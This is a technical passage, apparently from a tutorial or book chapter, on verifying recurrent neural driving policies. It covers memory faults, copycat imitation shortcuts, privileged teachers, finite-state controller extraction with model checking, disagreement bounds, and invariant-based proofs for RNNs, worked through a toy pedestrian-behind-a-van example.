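After $t$ ticks, a starting error has shrunk to at most $\kappa^t$ of its original size. Contraction can also erase useful information. The leaky unit with $\lambda = 0.4$ is contractive and loses a starting error within a few ticks, but it loses the glimpse at the same rate, because both are differences in the same stored number. The exact log-odds unit has $\kappa = 1$, so it keeps the starting error forever, and new evidence has to outweigh it. A network that is not contractive, even over several ticks, needs a separate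 argument that new evidence will outweigh the starting error.

In a car, this fault would appear after a software restart or a camera blackout. Many networks start with a memory of all zeros, which in the log-odds unit would mean a probability of 0.5. The probability would still be 0.069 after three blanks, and the car would stop unnecessarily. To test for the fault, the team replays the same readings and actions from several starting memories, including some recorded on other drives, and measures how long the chosen actions differ.

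### Drives longer than the training sequences

The belief update is as correct at tick 72,000 as at tick 10. A recurrent network usually learns from clips of fixed length, and the training error doesn't measure how it behaves on drives longer than the clips. If the clips last 40 ticks, no training example links a reading to an action 500 ticks later.

Small errors can also build up. If the log-odds unit adds 0.01 too much at every tick, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 over a 40-tick clip, which is easy to miss. After five minutes at 20 ticks per second, the log-odds error is 60, and the network assigns a probability near 1 to a pedestrian at every van, or near 0 if the error has the opposite sign. Contraction limits this drift, since errors of size $\eta$ per tick add up to at most $\eta / (1 - \kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.98$, the total never exceeds 0.5, but a glimpse then loses half its weight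 in 34 ticks.

Weiss and colleagues showed such a failure directly in counting experiments, where an LSTM trained on counts up to 100 went wrong beyond 256. Driving benchmarks are harder to interpret, because a policy can score lower on longer routes without any failure of memory. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that one policy scored 84 on simulated routes of about 150 metres and 23 on routes of about two kilometres. The score is multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, so even a constant error rate gives lower scores on longer routes. This policy also has no memory between ticks that could fail. It does contain a GRU, but only to refine the planned path within a single tick, so a GRU in a network diagram doesn't establish that a policy is recurrent over time. Removing the GRU from a later version raised the score.

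A better test keeps the scene fixed and varies only the driving that came before it. The team runs the same approach to the van after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of ordinary driving, then compares the actions and the range of each memory component. A window policy passes by construction, as long as nothing else in the car carries state forward.

### Copying past actions

The belief update uses the car's last action only to predict how the road has changed, not as evidence of what was already there. In recorded human driving, the action is also evidence of what was there, because the driver could see things the detector missed.

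Suppose human drivers are already braking in 90% of crossings with a pedestrian and 10% of those without, regardless of the detector's output. In the recordings, the absence of braking then divides the odds of a pedestrian by 9. If the detector has reported a pedestrian once and then nothing twice, this correctly lowers the probability from 0.19 to 0.026. A network can learn this rule from the recordings, but when it drives the car itself, the absence of braking reflects only its own earlier choice. The network would treat that choice as evidence that the road is clear and keep driving.

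A cruder shortcut is to repeat the last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and illustrated it with a car at a red light. A policy that always repeats its last action has a tiny prediction error, because it mispredicts the human driver only at the time step when the light turns green, but it never drives off.

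Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) had already found this problem in driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, they trained policies on one camera image and the current speed in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cars that had stopped often failed to start again, and a larger share of test drives failed this way when the policies had more training data. They then trained the network to also predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues for speed. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. A single speed value is therefore enough memory for the shortcut.

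Wen and colleagues then measured copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the velocities, so a policy needed at least two observations to infer motion, and trained policies to imitate an expert that had the full state. They then fitted a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The prediction error was far smaller for the imitators than for the expert, by a factor of about three in one task and 38 in another. Some simulated cheetahs never started moving. Recurrent policies did no better than policies with a two-observation window, and sometimes did worse. In one task the recurrent policy scored −311, while the two-observation policy scored 1,750 and a policy with only the latest observation scored 1,300.

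For a verifier, the most important result is that the usual measure of imitation quality favored the policy that performed worse. Wen and colleagues trained a version that removed information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one. On a one-legged hopping robot, this version's error in predicting the expert's actions was ten times the ordinary policy's, but it earned more than twice the reward. A low error on held-out human driving therefore can't rule out that a policy is copying the previous action.

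Hiding past actions from the network is not enough either. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) cites the finding that networks commonly recover those actions from the sequence of observations. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues proposed an architecture to avoid this problem and reported that it beat earlier remedies in CARLA.

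The open driving recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 uses the order of training instead. It withholds the car's speed until the second stage and target points along the route until the third, in which the perception part stays frozen. With target points, the policy could learn another shortcut, steering at the point instead of reading the road, so KE:SAI withholds all of them in 75% of the third-stage examples. The policy also receives the frame from a second earlier, because with a single image the planner could infer motion in the scene only from the car's own speed. On six benchmarks, the finished policy matches the best published policies trained under the same conditions. These benchmarks measure overall driving, so a team that adopts the recipe still needs to test its own network for copying.

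Wen and colleagues' predictability measure is one such test, and it needs only logs of the expert and of the policy driving the car. A more direct test holds the past fixed and changes what the car should do next. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind, built from Waymo's recorded scenes by keeping one second of history and generating new goals that require a lane change, a turn or going straight on. At the van, the team could keep the whole history, insert a pedestrian in the last few frames, and check whether the policy keeps its speed, as a copycat would.

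### Learning from a teacher that knows more

Many driving policies still learn in simulation by imitating a teacher that has access to the full road state, while the student uses only sensor data. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with privileged information, then trained a camera-only planner on the teacher's trajectories.

An action that is right for a driver who knows the road state can be wrong for one who has only a belief about it. The teacher knows the road state, so at the van it stops if a pedestrian is there, otherwise drives on, and never collides. Suppose the student has a perfect belief and imitates the teacher perfectly, stopping as often as the teacher did after each history. After a glimpse and two blanks, it drives on 81% of the time, because that is how often nobody was there. Over all sequences of three readings, its collision probability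 is 0.035, three and a half times the limit. A better memory would not help, because the student's memory is already exact. The student also never learns to edge out to see past the van, because the teacher has no need to do so and never does.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of narrowing the gap between what the teacher and the student can see in CARLA. They changed the teacher so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view, braked for visible hazards nearby and slowed down at night and in heavy rain. The teacher's own score stayed the same. Students trained on the same amount of data improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on the long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on the short ones. These students had no memory between ticks. For a recurrent student, the change could go too far, because a teacher that ignores everything currently out of view never demonstrates braking for a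 pedestrian glimpsed two ticks ago. To demonstrate this, the teacher would have to act on a belief computed from the student's own readings.

In the highway experiments with independently hidden vehicles, Haklidir asked how strongly a student should follow such a teacher. The student received its last three observations, and its training combined the ordinary reward with a penalty for departing from the teacher. With half of the neighbouring vehicles hidden at each step, three training runs per method gave these returns:

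| Weight on imitating the teacher | Average return | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| no teacher, latest observation only | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| constant, low (0.01) | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| constant, higher (0.1) | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| adapted to the network's uncertainty | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| falling steadily from 0.5 to 0.01 | 116.5 | 103.3 |

Training worked best when the teacher's influence started strong and then faded. The adaptive method was meant to follow the teacher more closely whenever the network was uncertain, but in the run Haklidir examined, the weight stayed near its minimum for all but about 2,800 of 50,000 steps. Each method had only three runs, and the first row differs in memory as well as in teaching. Returns are also a weak measure of absolute safety. With the constant low weight, collisions occurred in 27% of episodes at this level of occlusion and in 18% at the mildest. The results are useful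 for deciding how to train, but they don't show that a fading teacher closes the gap.

To find the gap in a particular policy, the team runs pairs of simulations with identical sensor readings but different road states, such as a van that does or doesn't hide a pedestrian. Where the teacher acts differently within a pair, no student can copy both actions. The team checks what the student does in those cases, especially whether it ever slows down just to get a better view.

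### Inputs unlike the training data

A belief tracker computes how probable each reading is, so it can raise an alarm after a run of very improbable ones. A recurrent network does not compute this probability. It produces a new memory and an action from any image, even if that memory is far from any that occurred in training. The next update starts from that memory, and unless the network is contractive, ordinary images may not bring it back close to those from training. A burst of glare could therefore affect the driving long after it has passed. In a policy that uses only a fixed window of recent frames, the glare's direct effect ends when the last affected frame leaves the window.

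Driving policies perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. The best policy of Codevilla and colleagues succeeded in 83% of drives in regular traffic under training conditions, but in 56% in a new town with new weather. They also noticed that it reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data. In September 2026 Andreas Geiger presented Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes with objects and situations absent from the policies' training data. According to the summary in KE:SAI's *Talks*, leading policies did much worse on them and sometimes ignored the new obstacles. These results measure whole policies, so they don't show how much of the decline, if any, comes from the memory.

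One safeguard is to record the memory vectors from training and raise an alarm when the current one is far from all of them. This would catch some failures, but it would miss a strange obstacle that the network ignores, because the memory vector would be the same as on an empty road and therefore close to those recorded in training. The disagreement alarm in Haklidir's experiments had a similar weakness, since it did not go off for hidden vehicles. Haklidir suggests training the predictors on the full road state, which a simulator can supply, but has not tested this.

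The test therefore has to compare the network's behavior with what is actually on the road. Paired routes are a good basis, but to test memory, the unfamiliar object should appear briefly and then disappear behind something before the car has to act. The team can then check whether the car's action still depends on the object.

### Which departures matter for safety

Exact tracking is a convenient standard, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a belief requires perfect knowledge of how the system behaves, which no one has for a road. The exact filter that started at 0.01 instead of 0.1 applies Bayes' rule without error, but it still drives on after any single glimpse, and its collision probability at the van is 0.035, above the limit. The two-node latch meets the limit without tracking any probabilities.

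A departure matters only if it changes an action that the safety claim depends on. Copying and the teacher gap are always worth treating as safety problems, because they affect how the policy chooses its action, and even a perfect belief would not fix them. Forgetting is dangerous only while the forgotten evidence should still change the action. A wrong start matters mostly in the first seconds after a restart, or while an obstruction blocks new evidence. The verifier can't tell in advance how far drift or unfamiliar inputs will move the memory, so it is prudent to assume that they affect safety until a test or a bound shows otherwise.

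Other departures affect only what an engineer can read from the network. For example, a probe might give 0.4 after a first glimpse when the exact belief is 0.57, but the car should slow down at either value. The correct action is also unchanged when the memory has dropped details irrelevant to the reward. These errors make the probe's probabilities unreliable, but they are not a reason to retrain the policy.

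The action rule can also make up for a weak memory. The leaky latch exceeded the limit because the car waited for all three readings before deciding. If the same car stops at the first glimpse, the collision probability falls to 0.0064 regardless of how quickly the memory fades. However, the car then makes needless stops at the latch's higher rate.

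## Extracting a finite-state controller and model-checking it

Model checking can give a collision probability for a policy whose memory is finite. Tests on pairs of histories can't, though they can locate a fault in a network's memory. Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu developed a way to apply model checking to a trained recurrent policy. They extract a finite-state controller from the network, check it on a stated POMDP, and use the result to decide what to repair. The first version, in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), used memory designed by hand and took only the controller's actions from the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracted the memory as well, and Carr and colleagues tested the full procedure on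 larger problems in 2021.

### Turning the memory into a table

The procedure starts with a POMDP whose probabilities are known. Carr and colleagues first compute a policy that sees the true state, simulate it, and record the readings it would have received and the actions it took. They then train an LSTM to predict these actions from the readings. A common drawback of this approach is that a policy that sees the true state doesn't demonstrate how to gather information. In the benchmark RockSample, a rover can check from a distance whether a rock is worth drilling. The original policy never checks because it already knows which rocks are worth drilling, so the researchers had to add occasional checks to the training data. Even then, on a medium-sized version, the extracted controller earned only 15.0, compared with 19.2 for a conventional solver.

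The next step makes the memory finite. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced the technique, which they call quantized bottleneck insertion. The bottleneck is a small network with two halves. An encoder $E$ compresses the memory $m$ into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ reconstructs the memory from the rounded numbers:

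$$k = \text{round}(E(m)), \qquad \hat m = D(k).$$

Training makes $\hat m$ as close as possible to $m$ on memory values recorded while the policy runs. The code $k$ can take at most $3^B$ values, or 6,561 for $B = 8$. Koul and colleagues then insert the bottleneck into the loop that carries memory from one tick to the next, so that each update starts from $\hat m$ instead of $m$. The code now contains everything the network remembers. If the rounding makes the policy worse, they train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.

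To obtain the controller, Carr and colleagues run the modified network on the POMDP and record every code, action, reading and next code. Each code that occurs becomes a memory node, and the records form a table of moves between nodes. The network's output layer supplies the action probabilities for each node and reading. Usually only a tiny fraction of the possible codes occur. In a network that Koul and colleagues trained on the Atari game Pong, a 64-unit bottleneck allowed about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ codes. Only about 380 appeared, and merging equivalent nodes left three or four.

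The leaky one-unit network at the van, with a shrink factor of 0.4 and the usual threshold of 0.05, is small enough that we can do this by hand. Suppose a one-unit bottleneck sorts the network's accumulated evidence $e$, which starts at 0, into three codes as follows.

| Code | Range of $e$ | Decoded $e$ | Next code after a blank | Next code after a glimpse | Action after the third reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
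| low | below −0.4 | −1.0 | low | high | drive on |
| middle | −0.4 to 1.45 | 0.2 | low | high | stop |
| high | above 1.45 | 2.7 | middle | high | stop |

For example, a blank at "high" gives $0.4 \times 2.7 - 0.865 = 0.215$, which falls in the middle range. The controller starts at "middle" and ends at "low" after two of the eight possible sequences: three blanks, and a glimpse followed by two blanks. The original network drives on after only those two sequences, so the controller matches its decisions on all eight.

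### Checking the controller and choosing a repair

The controller and the POMDP form a finite product chain, and a model checker computes the probability that the chain satisfies the temporal-logic specification. For the three-code controller, the case of three blanks contributes $0.0064$ to the collision probability, and the case of a glimpse and two blanks contributes $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.0096$. The total of 0.016 exceeds the limit of 0.01.

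When a specification fails, the same computation shows where, because it gives a success probability for every combination of state and memory node. Carr and colleagues use the set of combinations whose probability is too low as their counterexample. They then have to decide whether the controller has too few memory nodes to copy the network properly or the network needs more training.

They decide by the entropy of the controller's action choices at the critical combinations. For an action distribution $\pi$ over $|A|$ actions, the entropy is

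$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log_{|A|} \pi(a),$$

which is 0 when the controller always picks the same action and 1 when it picks all actions equally often. If the average is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the choices look arbitrary and the network gets more training. If it is below, the controller gets more memory, up to a fixed maximum, after which the procedure returns to training. (The outline in the 2020 paper gives this rule the other way round, but its later sections agree with the 2021 version.) In the experiments, entropy fell as the network saw more training data. With little data, controllers with more nodes often made more arbitrary choices than smaller ones, so adding memory too early can be counterproductive.

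The van example shows a weakness in the rule. The three-code controller never chooses at random, so its entropy is 0 and the rule adds memory. But the controller already copies the network exactly, and the fault is that the network forgets. Entropy measures how random a network's choices are, and a network can choose wrongly without any randomness. A verifier can check more directly by comparing the network's actions with the controller's on the critical histories. If they agree, the network needs retraining, and if they differ, the controller may need more memory.

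For retraining, Carr and colleagues generate new data that start from the critical states. They also adjust the teacher. For a reading $o$, they choose the action probabilities that maximize the success probability in the worst state that could have produced it:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid o)} \; \min_{s \text{ producing } o} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, p(s').$$

Here $p(s')$ is the success probability from state $s'$ that the model checker has just computed. The adjusted teacher must act the same way in all states that produce the same reading, which narrows the gap between its information and the student's. However, it uses only the latest reading and ignores how likely each state is. If the specification did not require getting past the van, the adjusted teacher would always stop there after a blank reading.

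### Results on gridworlds

Carr and colleagues' main experiment was Navigation, in which an agent crosses a square grid to a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. The agent sees only the cells around it. They ran ten rounds of training and extraction on each grid and compared the results with PRISM-POMDP, a tool that searches for a near-optimal policy directly. The probabilities in the table are for reaching the goal without a collision.

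| Grid | States | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.84 in 74 s | 0.80 in 123 s |
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 in 1,035 s | 0.92 in 160 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 in 312 s |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85 in 2,561 s |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.98 in 8,173 s |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 in 61,350 s |
| 40 × 40 | not given | out of memory | no result within 100,000 s |

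On the 5 × 5 grid, training and retraining the network took 206 seconds, extracting the controller and building the chain took 80, and checking the chain took only about two. Building and checking the chain take up more of the time as the model grows, and they were the main reason the 40 × 40 grid, whose chain had millions of states, timed out.

The extracted memory was often much better than a handmade one. In a maze with 12 rows, the controller with handmade memory needed about 100 steps on average to reach the goal, and the extracted one needed 23. More memory generally helped up to a bound of about six to eight, but gains beyond that were small. For tasks with several stages, including the agent's progress through the specification in the model also helped. On a small slippery grid where the agent had to keep travelling between two places, this raised the success probability from 0.80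 to 0.85.

These results show that the procedure works on models far larger than the older tool could handle, but the models are still much simpler than real driving. The agent has four moves and at most 256 possible readings, and the researchers know every probability in the model because they wrote it. For the grids of 20 × 20 and above, they trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid. The high values on these larger grids don't necessarily mean better policies, because a larger grid probably leaves more room to avoid a single moving obstacle. Even a success probability of 0.97 means 3% of runs fail, which is three times the illustrative limit at the van.

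### Why the guarantee does not cover the network

Carr and colleagues, who developed the method, raise the main objection to it, which is that the extracted controller is only a prediction of the network's behaviour, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to the network. They also mention that the same code, action and reading may lead to different next codes. Their table keeps only one of these, so it can differ from the network even on histories that occurred during extraction.

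A different bottleneck for the same leaky network shows how serious this can be. Suppose training produces only two codes, with the boundary at $e = 0.1$, and the decoder turns "low" into −1.0 and "high" into 2.7. A blank at "high" again gives 0.215, but this now counts as "high", so the decoder restores it to 2.7. Because this happens at every tick, the memory of the glimpse never fades, and the result is the latch, with its collision probability of 0.0064. A model checker would correctly report that this controller meets the limit, even though the network it came from has a collision probability of 0.016 and does not meet it.

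Extraction can also make a policy worse. Koul and colleagues extracted machines from networks for six Atari games. In four games, the machines matched or nearly matched the original scores after further training, but in Breakout the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first board, the player must press a button to continue, and the extracted machine never pressed it. The bottleneck reconstructed this rare memory value badly because it had mostly learned the common ones, even though its training data included random actions to add variety. A bottleneck could lose the memory of a rare glimpse behind a van in the same way.

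### Deploying the controller

The simplest repair is to run the controller instead of the network in the car. The model checker's result then applies to the software that drives, though still only on the stated model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that a self-driving car's behavioural planner, which decides whether to stay in lane or proceed through an intersection, for example, is typically a finite-state machine already. Engineers may start with fewer than five states and end up with three interacting machines of more than 20 states each, which are almost impossible to analyse or debug by hand. Three machines of 20 states have 8,000 joint states, which is a small number for a model checker.

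A controller table built from simulated runs has no entry for combinations that never occurred in them, and the team has to close any such gaps before deployment. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this could be a large problem. In versions of Atari games with random events, different episodes produced mostly different codes, so a new episode would often reach codes that earlier ones had not recorded.

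If the readings come from a finite set and the bottleneck is in the memory loop, the team can build a complete table without simulation. The team starts from the first code, feeds its decoded value to the network with every possible action and reading, and records the next codes. It repeats this for each new code until no more appear. The resulting controller matches the rounded network exactly. Deploying the table is still better than deploying the network, because a tiny numerical difference between two processors could push a value across a rounding boundary. If there are too many reachable codes to list, the controller needs a default action for missing entries, and the model checker must include that default in its calculation.

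The other drawback is lost performance. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on much larger models than most earlier work used. Their system, Lexpop, trains an LSTM policy by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't need a teacher that sees the state. It then extracts a controller in one of two ways.

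One way to extract a finite-state controller is with Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm. It arranges recorded histories in a tree, then merges branches whose later actions are statistically indistinguishable. With enough data, it recovers the network's finite controller, if there is one. But a statistical test rarely detects a difference between branches that occur only a few times, so Alergia could wrongly merge "glimpse, blank" with "blank, blank" if glimpses are rare in the recordings.

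The other way replaces the rounded bottleneck with one that outputs a probability for each node. Hudák and colleagues argue that rounding each unit separately makes the number of codes grow exponentially, whereas their design lets the user set the number of nodes directly. It also allows random moves between nodes. They query the trained network for every combination of node and reading, so the table has no gaps, but some entries may rest on combinations that did not occur in training.

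On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs, and both extraction methods gave controllers with a success probability of 0.58. On two other large problems, the better controller came within about one percentage point of the network. These controllers had only three to six nodes and did much better than those from a leading conventional solver, which reached 0.40 on the drone problem. These results are good for planning, but a loss of even one percentage point would use up the entire collision limit at the van.

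### Bounding disagreement

If the car has to run the original network, the team can try to show that it rarely departs from the controller. Imagine running both policies on the same simulated road, with the same starting state and the same random events. Each has its own memory, but as long as they choose the same actions, the road changes in the same way and both receive the same readings. The two runs are therefore identical until the first tick at which the actions differ. If that never happens in $T$ ticks, either both runs fail or neither does. The network can fail only if the controller also fails or the two disagree at some point, which gives

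$$P(\text{network fails}) \le P(\text{controller fails}) + P(\text{actions differ at some tick up to } T).$$

The last probability is at most the sum of the per-tick disagreement probabilities. If the policies choose actions at random, the same argument works with the total variation distance between their action distributions, because the simulation can pair their random choices so that the actions differ with probability equal to that distance.

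Small chances of disagreement add up over a crossing. Suppose a crossing takes ten seconds and the car makes 20 decisions per second, for a total of 200. If the chance of disagreement is 0.0001 at each decision, the sum is 0.02, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 even if the controller never fails. With the latch as the controller, the bound is 0.0264. To stay within the limit with the latch, the chances of disagreement can sum to at most 0.0036, or an average of 0.000018 per decision.

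An agreement rate of 99.99% per decision is therefore not enough for this proof. The network may still be safe, because many disagreements are harmless. The leaky network and the latch disagree only after a glimpse and two blanks, which happens in 5.0% of crossings. The bound is therefore $0.0064 + 0.0502 = 0.0566$, more than three times the network's true collision probability of 0.016. In about four-fifths of the disagreements, nobody is behind the van. If the team can show that certain disagreements never cause a failure, such as those in which only the network stops, it can leave them out of the sum.

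The bound is of little use in simulation, where the team can count collisions directly. About 300 independent simulated crossings without a collision support the limit of 0.01 with 95% confidence, while showing that disagreement is below 0.0036 at the same confidence takes about 830 crossings without a disagreement. The bound is more useful when a proof shows that the two policies agree on every possible history, since the disagreement term is then zero. It can also help with recorded drives, because comparing actions doesn't require knowing what was behind the van. The recordings must come from drives by the network or the controller, though, because another driver would produce different histories.

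Steering and braking commands are continuous, so two policies will almost never output exactly the same number. The team can group similar commands, such as all braking within a narrow range, and count only differences between groups. But commands in the same group can still move the car slightly differently, so the two runs are no longer identical. The team must therefore compute the controller's failure probability for the worst sequence of commands that the groups allow.

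### Controllers for uncertain road models

So far, the probabilities in the road model have been fixed. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, allow each probability to lie anywhere in a range. They extract a controller from a recurrent network, compute its exact worst-case performance over all the ranges, and find a model within them that produces this worst case. They then train the network further on that model and repeat the cycle. The training is not guaranteed to improve performance. They note that the network's performance, unlike the extracted controller's, can only be estimated by simulation.

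With a range of 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the detector's miss rate can vary from tick to tick, but only within that range. The range therefore doesn't cover an obstruction that hides the pedestrian at every tick, unless the road state includes the obstruction or the range extends to 1.

A list of complete models fits that problem better. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) describes an algorithm for controllers that must work on every model in a finite list when the true model is unknown. The algorithm finds the model on which the current controller does worst, improves the controller on that model, and repeats. For the van, the list could contain one model with independent misses and one in which the first result always persists. The latch then does worst on the second model, at 0.04.

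Hudák and colleagues combine this approach with recurrent networks. On a drone problem with 3,200 possible models, their controllers had a typical worst-case success probability of 0.59, against 0.01 for the 2025 algorithm. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the 2025 algorithm was so slow on this problem that they had to restrict it to controllers without memory. On smaller problems, the 2025 algorithm did better.

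They also found that extraction is harder in this setting, because the memory has to track both the state and which model might be true. On one obstacle-avoidance problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as training improved the network. A version of the extraction network without the finite bottleneck matched the original's performance, so the limit on memory caused the gap. A team that keeps improving its driving network should therefore expect to repeat the extraction and check whether the controller still has enough nodes.

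### From grids to roads

None of these papers tests the method on a driving policy, but their model sizes suggest what might be feasible. A single crossing with 100 car positions, 20 car speeds, 50 pedestrian positions, 5 pedestrian speeds and 2 van heights has one million road states. With an eight-node controller, the product chain has at most eight million states, which current model checkers can handle. Adding a second pedestrian multiplies this by 250, to two billion. The method could therefore suit a library of small, well-defined situations better than a model of a whole street.

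Camera input is a harder problem than the number of road states. Koul and colleagues handled images by adding a second bottleneck, which turns the network's image features into codes. For Breakout, this produced about 1,500 to 1,900 different codes. Atari games supply the images automatically, but model-checking a driving controller of this kind would require the probability of every image code in every road state. The codes have no assigned meaning, so the verification team would have to estimate these probabilities from staged or simulated scenes, and repeat the work after each retraining.

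The method is more practical if the recurrent policy receives a small set of detector outputs, such as "glimpse" and "blank". Developers can then measure the detector's errors separately and extract a controller from the decision-making part alone. An end-to-end driving network has no such interface, so its developers would have to add one to use this method with a manageable observation model.

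## Bounding the recurrent network directly

A verifier can also keep the original network and compute its reachable set, which contains every combination of road state and network memory that can occur. If the set contains no collision, the car cannot collide in the stated model, and there is no disagreement term to add. Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to compute, so most methods compute a larger set with a simpler shape, called an over-approximation. A proof based on the larger set is still valid, but if that set contains a collision, the result is inconclusive because the collision may be among the extra combinations that never occur.

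### One memory unit over three ticks

Suppose a car should pass the van at 5 m/s but arrives 1 to 2 m/s too fast. Its network has a single memory unit $m$, which starts at 0 and equals the speed that the car sheds at each tick. If $v$ is the speed above the target, then

$$m' = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,m + 0.5\,v), \qquad v' = v - m'.$$

A ReLU's output is never negative, so the unit can brake but not accelerate. The car must stay within 2 m/s of its target speed.

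The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps a separate lower and upper limit for each quantity. After the first tick, $m$ is between 0.5 and 1. Subtracting this from a speed between 1 and 2 gives a new $v$ between 0 and 1.5. The true range is only 0.5 to 1, because the car always loses half of its excess speed at this tick. The lower limit of 0 combines the slowest start with braking that only the fastest start would cause. The next tick begins from these loose limits, so the error grows.

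| Tick | $m$, interval bounds | $m$, true range | $v$, interval bounds | $v$, true range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.25 to 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −2.5 to 1.25 | −0.5 to −0.25 |

By the third tick, the bounds allow a speed 2.5 m/s below the target, so they can't prove the requirement, even though the car never falls more than 0.5 m/s below the target. They also put the ReLU's input between −0.5 and 1.25, so they don't rule out the ReLU outputting zero, although it can't do so at this tick. A ReLU is called unstable when its computed input range includes both positive and negative values, and unstable ReLUs cause most of the difficulty in the methods below.

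An invariant is a set of situations that includes every starting one and that the system cannot leave at any tick, so using one avoids following the ticks one by one. Here, the box with $m$ from 0 to 2 and $v$ from −2 to 2 is an invariant. The new $m$ is either 0 or the average of the old $m$ and $v$, so it stays between 0 and 2. Since the unit only brakes, $v$ never rises. If the unit outputs 0, $v$ stays the same. If it brakes, then $v$ was at least $-m$, so the new value, $(v - m)/2$, is also at least $-m$ and therefore at least −2. This proves the requirement for a drive of any length.

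Interval bounds fail even on this one-tick check, because from the same box they allow $v$ to fall to −4. The proof works because it treats the two cases of the ReLU separately and keeps track of how $m$ and $v$ are related.

### Unrolling the network

Unrolling the recurrent network makes one copy of the memory update per tick. The result is a feedforward network whose input is the readings from all the ticks. If the network uses ReLUs, the verifier can write it as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. A solver then either finds a run that violates the property or proves that none exists.

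*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) applies unrolling to a controller in a feedback loop. The controller is a network with 16 memory units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. The property to verify is that, after a given number of time steps, the pendulum is no more than a chosen angle to the left of vertical. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes it the same way three times, and it falls. The paper replaces the pendulum's equations with a ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

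The program grew faster than linearly with the horizon, from 336 constraints at one tick to 6,181 at eight with the more compact of two encodings, and to 13,881 with the other. The network chooses an action at every tick, and the procedure adds a new copy of the whole history for each choice, so eight ticks need $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ copies of the memory update. At eight ticks, the solver took about 0.7 seconds with the compact encoding and between 240 and 693 seconds with the other. An encoding that shares the copies between ticks would grow only linearly with the horizon, but the solver's worst-case time would still be exponential in the number of ReLUs.

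### Inferring an invariant

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies. They cut the recurrent connection and treat the memory as an ordinary input that can take any value within stated limits. They also add the tick number $t$ as an input. The limits have a fixed form,

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1),$$

and the method searches for suitable numbers $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$.

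Each candidate has to pass two checks, both on a network only one input larger than the original. The first is that memory within the limits at one tick stays within them at the next. The second is that no memory within the limits leads to a bad output. If the first check fails, the limits are too tight, and if the second fails, they are too loose, so the search adjusts them and tries again. If it runs out of candidates, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or proving it may need an invariant of another form.

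The fixed form can be very loose on long runs. Suppose a unit follows $m' = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,m + x)$, with inputs $x$ up to 3. Its memory never exceeds 6, but it can reach 3 after one tick, so $\alpha_u$ must be at least 3 and the upper limit after 20 ticks is at least 60. Jacoby and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments and could generally prove fewer properties at longer horizons. A contractive update guarantees that the memory stays bounded, but the method can use this only if its template allows a constant limit.

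The evaluation used six speaker-recognition networks with two to eight memory units and about 220 units in total. The property to be proved was that changing each input number by at most 0.01 could not raise the second-ranked speaker above the first. At horizons of 2 to 20 ticks, the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%) and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. On a smaller network, the method handled 180 ticks in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

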